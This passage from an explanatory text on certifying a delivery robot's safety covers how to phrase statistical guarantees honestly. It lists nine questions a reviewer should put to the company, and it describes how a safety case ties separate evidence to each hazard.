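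In an online discussion of *proveably safe self driving cars*, one participant suggested saying "provable safety modulo assumptions" instead, and another preferred "guarantee" because shops also guarantee their goods. But a shop's guarantee usually entitles the customer to a repair or refund, which a statistical guarantee does not. The company could not justify the label "certified safe", but it can avoid the problem by writing out the full claim: "With 95% confidence, the robot fails in at most 4.5% of deliveries to addresses drawn from this list in spring."

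### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives the delivery robot's certificate should ask the company:

1. Which kinds of harm does the score count, and which has it left out?
2. Who or what decided whether each run succeeded, and how often is that judgement wrong?
3. Which groups of sites or people have their own bounds, and did the testers choose those groups before seeing the results?
4. How many runs will the whole fleet make in a year, and how many failures of each severity does the bound allow?
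5. What do all the robots share, such as a server, a map or a team of remote operators, and what happens when it fails?
6. Who might want the robot to fail, and has anyone tried to make it fail on purpose?
7. Is the tested version the one now in use, and if not, what evidence covers the changes?
8. How many other tests did the company run, and what were their results?
9. What result during operation would make the company withdraw the certificate?

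The answers belong in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company would list the ways its robot could cause harm and give separate evidence about each. A proof about braking, together with tests of the brakes and the obstacle detector, could support the claim that the robot rarely hits people. Disconnecting the server during a trial would show how the fleet behaves without it. The 4.5% bound would support only a narrow claim about failed deliveries, and the company would still have to explain why those failures are harmless.

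If the safety case depends on several statistical bounds, the company has to divide the error probability among them, as it would for several versions of the policy. The resulting confidence level still doesn't include the chance that the company has missed a hazard.
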